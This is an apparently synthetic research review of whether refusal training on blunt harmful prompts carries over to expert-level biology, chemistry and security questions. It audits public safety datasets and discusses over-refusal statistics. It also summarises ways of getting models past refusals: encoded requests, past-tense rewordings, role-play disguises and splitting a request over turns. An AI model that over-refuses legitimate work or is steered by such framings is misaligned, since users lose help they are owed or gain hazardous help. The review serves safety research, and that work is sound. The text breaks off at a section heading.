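# Do refusals learned from blunt harmful requests carry over to expert-level hazard questions?

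## How refusals are trained, and what separates a blunt request from an expert one

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Their first and longest stage of training, on a vast amount of text, teaches them biology, chemistry and computer security, among other subjects, and some of that knowledge could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore add a later stage, refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline some requests. The refusal data for this stage consists of prompts together with model answers or preference labels.

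Part of that material consists of blunt requests, which are short prompts that state a harmful aim in everyday language. A virologist does not write that way, and neither does a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their computers and find the weak points. An expert-level query is a hazardous question that takes specialist knowledge to write, or even to recognise as hazardous. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model that learned to refuse blunt requests also refuses expert ones, because most developers do not publish their refusal data and the refusal a user sees may not come from the model.

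### From examples to a refusal

The usual starting point is supervised fine-tuning. Trainers pair each prompt with the answer they want and adjust the model until that answer becomes likely. For refusals, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the method, they mix ordinary prompts and helpful answers with toxic prompts whose target answer is a refusal. Training then lowers one quantity across the whole mixture:

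loss = − average over examples of Σ log P(next fragment of the target answer | prompt, answer so far)

This formula has no term for harm. The model lowers its loss by giving refusal text a high probability after certain prompts, and it can use any feature of those prompts that predicts refusal, whether that is the danger of the request or wording that happens to accompany it. Drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that making refusals about 5% of the training data is enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, reports another finding from the same work, that a model trained on too much safety data starts to refuse safe prompts.

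Preference training often follows the supervised stage. Trainers collect two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. In the safety pairs described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful, and a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal when the prompt is safe. The prompts came from the same datasets as the supervised stage, so the comparisons refined the model's responses to familiar kinds of request without introducing new ones.

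OpenAI has moved away from a plain choice between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method behind GPT-5: supervised examples in which the model reasons over a written policy, then reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. A harmless overview with a safer alternative can earn a lot. In such a model a low refusal rate (the share of prompts refused) is compatible with safe behaviour, which makes refusal rates harder to compare across generations of models.

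Models trained on the same prompts can refuse at very different rates, depending on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three small models on 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety prompts, once with plain target answers and once with written reasoning before each decision. They then measured over-refusal, the refusal of requests that deserve an answer, on 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of these before training, 36.0% after training on plain answers and 0.8% after training with reasoning. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.0%, 59.6% and 42.8%, respectively.

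Later training can also weaken refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models whose last stretch of pretraining used web text refused fewer harmful prompts after DPO on general chat preferences than they had after supervised training. The refusal rate fell by 1.6 percentage points on one test set and by 15.5 on another.

### Refusals the model did not write

Many products surround the model with a provider filter, a separate classifier that can block a request before the model runs or an answer afterwards. The user gets no answer whether the filter blocks or the model refuses. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which tested AI agents on 107 biology tasks. They searched each run's log for traces of a provider's filter, such as a fixed error sentence or a stop code, and had a second model read the remaining runs for refusals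 by the agent itself. On the 61 tasks they adapted from published research, the filter around OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of attempts and the model refused 4%.

Requests blocked by the filter never reach the model, so nobody can tell how the model would have responded to that 40%. Without the filter, its refusal rate could be anywhere from 4% to 44%. The total reflects the filter and the model together, so it is a poor guide to what the model learned from refusal training.

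Filters can also change while the model's name stays the same. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 398 high-risk biology prompts in May 2026 and again in July. Its refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and the share of refusals that came from the programming interface rather than from text the model wrote rose from 0% to almost 100%. Someone who saw only the two refusal rates might mistake the effect of a filter for the effect of training.

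A model sometimes fails to answer a question because it does not know the answer, and grading rules can hide this. Marshall and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it offers generic or adjacent information in place of the substance requested, but both cautious and ignorant models give such replies. A fluent but wrong reply counts as an answer. Human readers can distinguish these cases, as Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) did in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* with a sample of replies from Arabic-capable models. Of 44 replies to harmful prompts that fell short of a proper refusal, 25 gave harmful help, 9 were partial refusals that leaked something, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 redirected the user to something safe.

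A model can also fail to refuse a specialist question because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the hazard. A refusal test therefore needs a separate knowledge test, especially when comparing models that differ in ability.

### What an expert changes about a question

Most expert questions in hazardous fields are dual-use, meaning the answers can help with both legitimate work and causing harm. Yuan and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no boundary between answering and refusing fails here, because the same biology question may be safe to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in full.

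As a harmless parallel, suppose a school runs a tutoring program that may explain mathematics but must not do graded homework, and its trainers taught it to refuse with examples like "Do my homework for me".

Suppose a pupil asks for the residue of a function at its pole. Someone who has never studied complex analysis cannot tell that this is question 3 on the sheet, and no word in it resembles the training examples. The specialist vocabulary has removed every surface cue, meaning any word or phrase that is associated with forbidden requests in the data but does not make a request forbidden. Vocabulary can also add false cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording inside harmful training prompts. Its example is database commands such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which sound alarming in a safety context but are ordinary words to a programmer.

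Level of detail is separate from topic. The tutor may explain integration by parts but may not hand over the finished solution. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSafeIntent* that high-level answers were often still judged unsafe when they stayed on the risky topic, while answers that first turned the request into a safer task did much better. A single grading model made those judgments, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

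Experts also seldom state their aim, and the request itself may not reveal it. "Solve this equation" may come from a pupil with a deadline or from a retired engineer with a free afternoon. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one version of a technical request but refused another that asked for the same information. They attribute the difference to how strongly each version implied a harmful purpose.

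A user can also spread a forbidden request over several turns. A pupil whose tutor is not allowed to do homework could ask the tutor to factor an expression, then to substitute a value, then to simplify, and only the full sequence would break the rule. Refusal data made up of single prompts contains no examples of this, and single-prompt tests cannot detect it. Marshall and colleagues say they did not measure escalation over several turns. Wintermute and colleagues expect real misuse of biology agents to involve many exchanges, with laboratory results in between.

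Professional framing presents a request as part of a legitimate job, such as research, medicine or security work. A teacher preparing an answer key, for example, needs the same solution that the pupil must not have. The stated purpose may be true, but the text of the request cannot prove it. Marshall and colleagues would therefore handle part of the problem outside the model, by giving verified scientists access to dual-use material that general users would not get.

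Finally, the pupil uploads a photograph and types "fill in the blanks". Only the photograph shows that this is the graded sheet. Wintermute and colleagues built 46 of their tasks this way. The written request looks like routine laboratory work, and only analysing the attached sequence, structure or dataset reveals the hazard. A model cannot refuse such a task for the right reason unless it can do that analysis.

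Real expert queries combine several of these differences, so without some control, a low refusal rate on them does not show which difference caused it. Uppaal and colleagues point out that if researchers gather harmful and harmless prompts independently, the harmful ones may also be more technical or more specific, and a model may be reacting to that. To address this, they write benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, 115 such sets in all, and keep its difficulty and detail as constant as they can.

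### New prompts and new kinds of prompt

Carry-over means refusal of a kind of hazardous request that was absent from the refusal data, not just a new wording of one that was present. If the tutor's trainers hold back fifty rewordings of "Do my homework for me" and the tutor refuses all fifty, they know that it did more than memorise, but they still know very little about how it would respond to the residue question.

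In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned each of 2,500 English harmful prompts into as many as 15 variants per language, across 44 languages. A random split of the variants would have put near-copies of the test prompts into the training set, so they split by original prompt, using 2,000 originals and all their variants for training and holding out the other 500. This rules out leakage, but the 500 come from the same collection as the 2,000, so they test only the easier case of new prompts of the same kind.

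Translating prompts gives some indication of how a new kind of request can affect refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested existing models on a separate set of prompts, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals and to 13.7% of the translations. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. The English score did not predict the size or direction of the change.

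Zbib and colleagues also controlled the training. They fine-tuned five models on harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, then tested them on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. After fine-tuning, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 92.4% of harmful prompts on a benchmark mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, but only 43.3% in Arabizi. It had refused 30.0% in Arabizi before fine-tuning, so some of the refusal training did carry over. Refusal in Arabizi rose for all five models, but none reached 90%. The 92.4% and 43.3% figures come from different sets of prompts, and the automatic judge was less accurate on Arabizi, so the gap between them is approximate. Changing the script also leaves the subject matter the same, whereas an expert-level query may change the vocabulary, detail and apparent purpose all at once, so nobody can estimate the size of that effect from these results.

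### Why refusals of harmless requests count too

A model that refused everything would show perfect carry-over, so refusal rates on harmful prompts can mislead on their own. Zbib and colleagues therefore report refusal rates on both harmful and benign prompts. When they trained five models only on refusals, three were refusing more than 80% of benign prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. Refusal rates on harmful prompts were high throughout. When the training mixture included helpful examples, the best versions refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of benign ones. The two rates often move together. For example, a further round of DPO raised Llama's refusal rate from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful prompts and from 22.0% to 31.3% on benign ones.

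The harmless prompts have to be expert-level too, because a model that refuses any question containing the word "virus" can pass an over-refusal test made of everyday questions. Marshall and colleagues' set included harmless questions close to the hazardous topics, and the needless refusals of the two most over-cautious models clustered on those questions.

People disagree about which prompts count as harmless. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check their labels, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so some of the refusals counted as over-refusal on that set may be reasonable caution. Wintermute and colleagues say explicitly that an ideal agent could reasonably refuse some of their routine research tasks. They use refusals on those tasks to measure how strict a system is, and leave developers to decide how strict it should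 be.

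## What public refusal data contains and what a model could learn from it

Most of the harmful prompts in the best-known public datasets are short, plainly worded, and written by crowdworkers or other language models. A model would score well on them whether it had learned to respond to danger or only to wording, so the data alone cannot show whether refusals carry over to expert-level queries, though it does show how far they would have to.

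Some of these datasets are for training and others are for testing. AdvBench, with 520 harmful instructions, and the 939 questions of *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) are mainly tests, so a topic missing from them leaves a gap in what researchers measure. HH-RLHF, WildJailbreak and the set introduced in *BeaverTails* (2023) mainly supply training data, so a topic missing from them may leave a gap in what a model learns. Outsiders can inspect little beyond these public sets. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, describes the safety training data of all frontier models as closed, including models whose weights anyone can download. An audit of public sets therefore gives direct evidence about open research models but only weak evidence about commercial ones.

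### Fewer requests than the totals suggest

According to *Representation Noising* (2024), BeaverTails contains 333,963 question-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe. The questions come from earlier red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and the answers come from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. *RSafe* (2025) traces the whole set to just over 16,000 prompts, so each one appears about 20 times on average. This repetition is reasonable for teaching a model to tell good answers from bad ones, but a model learning which requests are dangerous has only about 16,000 distinct prompts to learn from.

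WildJailbreak has a similar structure. Its 262,000 or so pairs fall into four groups:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- 82,728 harmful requests in some disguise, such as a role-play
- 78,706 harmless requests in the same sort of disguise

The disguised harmful requests are rewrites of the plain ones, so all 132,778 harmful prompts come from the same 50,050 requests. The disguises vary the form greatly but add no new hazards.

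AdvBench has only 520 prompts, and much of it is repetitive. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the prompts were duplicates. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they ran the same check on an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. Twenty-four AdvBench prompts, or about 4.6%, are variations on one request about bombs, so a model that has learned to refuse that request gets credit for it 24 times.

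HarmBench, a later test set, has fewer duplicates than AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter found 16% at the 0.85 threshold, compared with 3.5% in a matching sample of mathematics problems. They work at Labelbox, which sells data labelling and so has some interest in finding fault with existing datasets, but AdvBench is public and anyone can repeat the count.

Researchers still use these sets. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards safer alternatives, includes AdvBench and 625 unsafe BeaverTails examples among its harmful test sets. Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of their main derivatives.

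### Who wrote the prompts, and how they sound

Anthropic built the HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") by asking crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose the better of two replies. For the harmless part, about 42,000 conversations, the workers tried to provoke harmful replies, and Anthropic deliberately did not define harm for them. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues found in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) that people interpreted the task very differently. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. Slurs and words about crime stood out among the frequent words.

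Language models wrote much of the rest. *Do-Not-Answer* prompted GPT-4 for 10 to 20 questions or templates on each of 61 specific harms, and reports that it typically produced a series of similar questions. GPT-4 also wrote WildJailbreak's plain requests. Crowdworkers without specific instructions are unlikely to write many expert-level queries. GPT-4 may have had more of the necessary specialist knowledge, but it didn't need that knowledge to give examples of general harms.

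The same prompts also keep reappearing. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) built its training set from 2,000 questions in a related Anthropic red-team collection. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) drew on that collection, AdvBench and five other public sources, and added questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) introduced a new training method but took 700 of its 1,000 supervised prompts from WildJailbreak and Aegis 2.0, another public safety set. One of the paper's examples is a request for an article on using blackmail in business negotiations.

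The wording is also uniform. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that every harmful prompt in AdvBench is a command. Golchin and Wetter listed the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined and found that an unusual number had openly criminal associations. Some of these phrases, such as "without getting caught", are made up of harmless words. Bianchi and colleagues report that two of their harmful test sets average between 9 and 10 words per prompt.

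Golchin and Wetter add that even minimally skilled wrongdoers rarely write this way. That is plausible, but they counted only what is in the datasets and collected no sample of real attacks for comparison. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* comes closer to such a comparison. It reports an average of about 6.3 tactics for getting past refusals per prompt in nearly 17,000 hostile prompts from real chat logs. Samples of 500 prompts from each of three public safety sets, including HH-RLHF, averaged between 1.8 and 2.1. But the researchers had already discarded log prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer from a lightly trained model. This probably removed many of the plain prompts and made the gap larger than a fair sample would show. The gap also measures disguise, which a technical question may not need.

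### Unintended lessons in the labels and answers

A surface cue can correlate almost perfectly with a label by accident. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) documents this in two training sets for guard models, the classifiers that check what other models write. One set has 10,651 refusals labeled "unharmful" and none labeled "harmful". The other has 19,636 labeled "unharmful" and 114 labeled "harmful". The labels are mostly right, since a refusal seldom does harm. But a guard model could score well on this data by learning to classify responses with apologetic phrases as safe, regardless of what follows the apology.

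The prompts in HH-RLHF show a similar pattern with identity terms. Chehbouni and colleagues found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, where people were trying to provoke the model, than in the helpfulness data. The small models they trained on the dataset over-refused, at rates that differed across demographic groups. The name of a religion isn't a hazard, so in at least this case, models seem to have learned to associate a word with the kind of prompts it appeared in.

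The preferred answers in HH-RLHF are also poor examples of how to refuse. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Training on these comparisons gives a model some signal about harm, but it also rewards many useless replies. Newer sets avoid this problem. In WildJailbreak, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed refusal for each plain harmful request.

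### How much concerns biology, chemistry and computer security

The published breakdowns seldom give a share for these fields, because most of them use categories designed for general misuse.

BeaverTails has 14 categories, one of which covers drug abuse, weapons and banned substances together. That category would include questions about both pistols and nerve agents, so even an exact count for it would not give the share on chemical weapons. BeaverTails' successor, PKU-SafeRLHF, has 19 categories, including economic crime, human trafficking and physical harm, according to *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026). Chehbouni and colleagues used automatic clustering to sort the HH-RLHF provocations into ten topics, none of which is biological, chemical or cyber. The "other illegal activities" topic may still include such questions, but there were too few to form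 their own cluster.

Sets with a fixed number of prompts per category are easier to interpret. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one such test set, CatQA, which has 50 questions in each of 11 categories. The table lists the closest category in each set.

| Set | Size | Closest published category | Share that can be read off |
|---|---|---|---|
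| HH-RLHF, harmless part | about 42,000 conversations | other illegal activities; drugs | none |
| BeaverTails | 333,963 pairs | drugs, weapons and banned substances; terrorism and organised crime | none, as the categories mix everyday and specialist hazards |
| WildJailbreak | 50,050 plain harmful requests | 13 general risk categories | none |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 questions | malicious uses (243); information hazards (248) | none, as both areas are broad |
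| CatQA | 550 questions | malware and viruses (50) | 9.1% cyber |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 instructions | system intrusion (10) | at least 2.3% cyber |

Public refusal data covers computer crime but lacks specialist wording. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort ten earlier test sets into 44 categories, and system intrusion was one of the most over-represented, alongside fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes. The common terms in Golchin and Wetter's lists include "hack" and "government database", but a penetration tester's question would rarely contain either.

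A model trained on public data has probably seen examples about computer security, so its refusals in that field would need to carry over to new vocabulary and greater detail. It may have seen very few examples about biology and chemistry, so its refusals there would also need to carry over to new subject matter.

A dataset can be balanced across topics and still contain only blunt requests. SALAD-Bench has 21,000 test questions in 66 categories, with at least 200 in each, but these counts don't measure how varied the wording is. Li and colleagues also noted in early 2024 that models already gave safe responses to about 99% of traditional harmful questions. When scores are that high, a test can't distinguish a model that understands hazards from one that has learned what harmful questions usually sound like.

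### Why refusals might stop short

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a general reason to expect gaps in refusal, which it calls mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses much more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas that its safety training didn't cover. On a harmful prompt from one of those areas, the model can still follow the instructions but may not refuse.

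Wei and colleagues' clearest evidence came from harmful requests written in a standard text encoding. Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, refused one request in plain English but answered it when it was encoded. GPT-4 also gave harmful answers to encoded requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models learned the encoding during pretraining, while the safety data, which they could not inspect, probably contained nothing like it. The models are long out of date, so the result matters now mainly for the reasoning behind it.

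The experiments behind the hypothesis did not include expert-level questions. Applying it to them requires three further claims: that the model knows the specialist material, that its refusal data does not cover that material, and that refusals learned from other requests do not generalize to it. Current models clearly know a lot of specialist material. The audit supports the second claim for public data, though commercial developers may have commissioned thousands of expert examples that outsiders have not seen. The third claim is the point in dispute, so the hypothesis can't be used to prove it.

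The comparison with encoded text is also imperfect. An expert-level query should be easier for a model to handle because it is ordinary prose, while an encoded request looks like nothing in the safety data. But decoding an encoded request recovers all its blunt words, and a technical question may not contain any.

Wei and colleagues describe another failure, **competing objectives**, in which training to be helpful or to follow instructions conflicts with training to be safe. Professional framing could plausibly cause this conflict, since a helpful assistant should answer a colleague who has a job to do. So if a model answers a hazardous question written in professional language, the cause might be the unfamiliar content or the training to be helpful, and the answer alone won't show which.

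"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle it calls safety-capability parity. It argues that making models larger would not by itself close the gap between what they can do and what their safety training covers, and might widen it if that training did not expand to cover the new abilities.

### Why refusals might carry over anyway

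The opposing argument, that refusals do carry over, also begins with pretraining. Pretraining text includes accident reports, arms-control treaties, laboratory safety manuals and security advisories. Much of this text is in specialist language, and predicting it well requires some grasp of which substances and actions are dangerous. If a model already has a concept of harm, refusal training only has to link refusal to that concept, and a few blunt examples might be enough. An expert-level query that activates the same concept would then be refused too, even if no refusal example resembled it.

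*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* offers some support. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with no added safety examples. The model generally replied safely when asked for its opinion of hateful or controversial claims, but it still produced unsafe replies when told to write in support of them. It already disapproved of the claims, then, but had not learned to refuse to argue for them. Adding 100 safety examples to the 20,000 instructions began to reduce harmful responses, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. One hundred examples seem too few to have taught the model what harm is.

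This evidence is weaker than it looks. The opinion questions mostly put "Do you think that" in front of a bigoted or contentious statement, and a model can answer "no" to that without knowing anything about laboratory hazards. People also discuss hate speech openly and at length, so a model that has a usable concept of it may not have an equally usable concept of danger in virology.

Fast learning is also consistent with both explanations. A hundred examples may be enough for a model to connect refusal either with a concept of harm or with short commands about crime. Bianchi and colleagues tested mostly on short, direct prompts, where both connections would produce refusals. Their over-refusal results suggest that wording played some part. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts. The set includes "Where can I shoot a photo?", which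 a model that responded only to danger would answer.

That was a small model from 2023. A more capable one may do better because it is more likely to recognise a specialist hazard, but it also has more specialist knowledge that its refusal data may not cover.

### A toy example

A small calculation shows how the same training data can be compatible with both outcomes. Suppose that a classifier sees only two features of a request. B stands for blunt wording and has the value 2 if the wording is blunt and 0 if it is not. H stands for hazard and has the value 1 if the request is hazardous and 0 if it is not. The training data has just two points:

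- (B, H) = (2, 1), a blunt hazardous request: refuse
- (B, H) = (0, 0), an ordinary harmless request: answer

Many lines separate these points. The line B = 1 does so by looking only at wording, and H = 0.5 does so by looking only at hazard. Both make no errors on the training data. A common way to choose is to take the maximum-margin boundary, the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest point on either side. With two points, it passes through the midpoint (1, 0.5) at right angles to the line that joins them:

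2B + H = 2.5

Wording (B) has twice the weight of hazard (H) here only because the two training points are further apart in B than in H. The probability of refusal is given by the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = 2B + H − 2.5.

| Request | (B, H) | Score | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt hazard (in training) | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary harmless request (in training) | (0, 0) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
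| Expert-level hazard (new) | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Harmless request in blunt wording (new) | (2, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The classifier gets all its training examples right, but it would probably make a mistake on both new requests, answering the expert-level hazard question and refusing the harmless one. Doubling every score would push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, but each request would stay on the same side of the boundary.

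If we add the two new cases to the training data, labeling (0, 1) "refuse" and (2, 0) "answer", wording no longer predicts the right response, and the maximum-margin boundary moves to H = 0.5. The classifier then gets all four cases right. Either new example alone would have moved the boundary there.

The argument from pretrained concepts fits into the same picture. Keep the original two training points, but let H have the value h when a hazard is present, so that a larger h represents a concept of danger that stands out more clearly. The boundary becomes

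2B + hH = 2 + h²/2

An expert-level hazard at (0, h) has h² on the left-hand side, so it falls on the refusal side whenever h is greater than 2. The harmless request in blunt wording falls on the answer side under the same condition. Two blunt training examples are therefore enough if hazard stands out more than wording does, but if it stands out less, the classifier gets both requests wrong. The disagreement between the two arguments is about the size of h, which nobody can determine from the refusal data.

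This illustrates underdetermined learning, where several rules fit the same examples, but it is not a model of an LLM. An LLM has an enormous number of features, learns many of them itself, and doesn't select among them by fitting a single straight line.

Public data now includes plenty of examples like (2, 0), such as WildJailbreak's 50,050 plain harmless requests. In the toy, one such example would fix the problem, because hazard is a single number that is always available to the classifier. Real hazards are many separate things, so a harmless question about killing weeds can teach a model that the word "kill" doesn't by itself make a request harmful, without teaching it which question about a protein is dangerous. If the model lacks the knowledge to recognize the danger, it in effect assigns the expert-level query an H of 0. The query then lands on the same point as an ordinary harmless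 request, so no boundary can separate the two.

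## Training experiments: changing the refusal data and testing on new kinds of request

The toy example did not show whether a model trained to refuse blunt requests learns to respond to the hazard or to the wording. Researchers can find out by training a model on known refusal data and testing it on kinds of request that the data leaves out. Ideally, they would train a model's refusals only on blunt requests about weapons, then ask it expert-level questions about the same weapons. A limited search of preprints found no such experiment.

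Researchers have run experiments that come close to testing this. Some change only the form of the request between training and testing, one changes the topic, and one trains the model on specialist questions from the start. Most use small open-weight models that run without a provider filter, so the refusals come from the model itself. All of these models are far less capable than today's best models, which may recognise hazards that a small model misses.

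### New prompts from familiar collections

The easiest test uses new prompts from the collection that supplied the training data. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on a mixture of harmless and harmful BeaverTails prompts and varied only the replies to the harmful ones. One version used the same refusal for every harmful prompt, another used the same fluent but unrelated sentence, and a third gave each harmful prompt its own safe reply.

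The model learned the fixed refusal within about 100 training steps and reproduced it almost perfectly on harmful prompts it had never seen. It learned the unrelated sentence just as fast and reproduced it just as well on the new prompts. A model can therefore score near-perfectly on held-out prompts without grasping what a refusal is for. The measure covered only harmful prompts, so on its own it can't rule out that the model gave the same reply to some harmless ones. The tailored replies scored much lower, but the score depends on matching the target's exact wording, so a safe reply that is worded differently can score low.

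Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions each, taking the harmful ones from a different public set for each model, and then tested all three on AdvBench. With fixed refusals as the target replies, the share of AdvBench prompts that drew a harmful answer was:

- 23.9% for Mistral-7B, trained on SORRY-Bench prompts
- 41.9% for Llama-3-8B, trained on BeaverTails prompts
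- 49.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Do-Not-Answer prompts

AdvBench is at least as blunt as the training sets, so refusals did not fully carry over even from one collection of blunt requests to another. Training on replies that explained why each request was harmful worked better than training on fixed refusals, with harmful-answer rates of 10.5%, 35.1% and 28.8% for the same three models. Evidently, what the target replies say matters as well as the choice of prompts.

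Training an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B on fixed refusals cut the share of its replies that a separate grading model judged unsafe from 92.5% to 44.6%. The share of replies with usable harmful detail fell much less, from 27.5% to 23.5%, which means much of the improvement came from replies that would have been of little use to anyone. The refusals did not last through a further round of training on 10,000 harmless instructions, after which the models taught fixed refusals gave harmful answers to between 74.8% and 86.5% of AdvBench prompts.

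*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) trains on 100 of HarmBench's 200 standard harmful requests, mixed with 1,000 ordinary conversations, and tests on the other 100. This split relies on HarmBench's requests being distinct, but Golchin and Wetter found duplicates among them. Even without duplicates, the training and test requests would both be plainly worded.

### A new form for the same kind of request

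Bianchi and colleagues also used LLaMA-7B for an early test of whether the form of the training requests matters. Their safety examples were all commands that GPT-3.5 had rewritten from questions, and 100 of them had been enough to begin reducing harmful responses. Training on the original questions instead still helped, but the model gave unsafe answers to malicious commands more often than models trained on commands or on an even mixture of the two. This is a very small change of form, since a question and a command can ask for the same thing in almost the same words.

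*WILDTEAMING at Scale* changed the form of the requests much more. Its training experiments started with Llama-2 7B and 300,000 general examples stripped of refusals, then added different combinations of WildJailbreak's plain and disguised requests. The table shows four of the tests. HarmBench contains plain harmful requests, and XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The two disguised test sets contain new prompts built the same way as the training data.

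| Safety data added | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
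| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on refusals of plain requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still gave harmful answers to most disguised ones. Both tests covered the same kinds of hazards, so a lack of training on those hazards can't explain the failures on disguised requests. Training on disguised requests alone carried over better, though incompletely, to plain ones, reducing harmful answers on HarmBench from 59.1% to 20.8%.

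This is the clearest evidence that a refusal learned from blunt requests can depend on their form, but it isn't an estimate of what would happen with expert-level queries. Unlike a virologist's question, a disguised prompt often contains instructions designed to override a refusal, and it may keep some of the blunt words.

A model trained on disguised harmful requests, with no harmless ones for contrast, refused 54.8% of harmless prompts in the same sort of disguise, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. Yet it refused only 7.2% of XSTest prompts, fewer than the model with no safety data, so XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a model could refuse every question that reads like a laboratory protocol and still do well on an over-refusal test made of everyday sentences.

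Adding public safety data did not always help. When the WildTeaming researchers added existing sets, including HH-RLHF, instead of WildJailbreak, the model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of HarmBench prompts, slightly more than with no safety data. They suspect that the preferred replies in such sets are only better than the alternatives and are poor examples for a model to imitate directly. That fits Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that few of the preferred HH-RLHF replies were proper refusals.

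Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that changing only the tense of harmful requests, from present to past, made many leading models of the time much less likely to refuse them. They then tried to fix this in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 50 of the 100 requests in a public test set, produced 394 past-tense rewordings and paired each with the same one-line refusal. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs together with ordinary conversations, then tested it on the other 50 requests. A request counted as answered if any of 20 attempts drew a harmful reply.

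Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies to 74% of the reworded requests. This fell to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training mixture, and to zero when they made up 5%. Once the refusal data included the new form, refusals carried over to requests the model had not seen in that form.

Over-refusal rose at the same time. The original model refused 3% of 100 borderline harmless requests on similar topics. The fine-tuned versions refused 6% when refusals made up 2% of the mixture, 22% at 5%, and 61% at 30%. Every version used the same number of refusal examples, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from roughly 19,300 to about 900. The extra over-refusal therefore came from too few examples of helpful answers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off.

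### A new topic, and the effect of over-refusal

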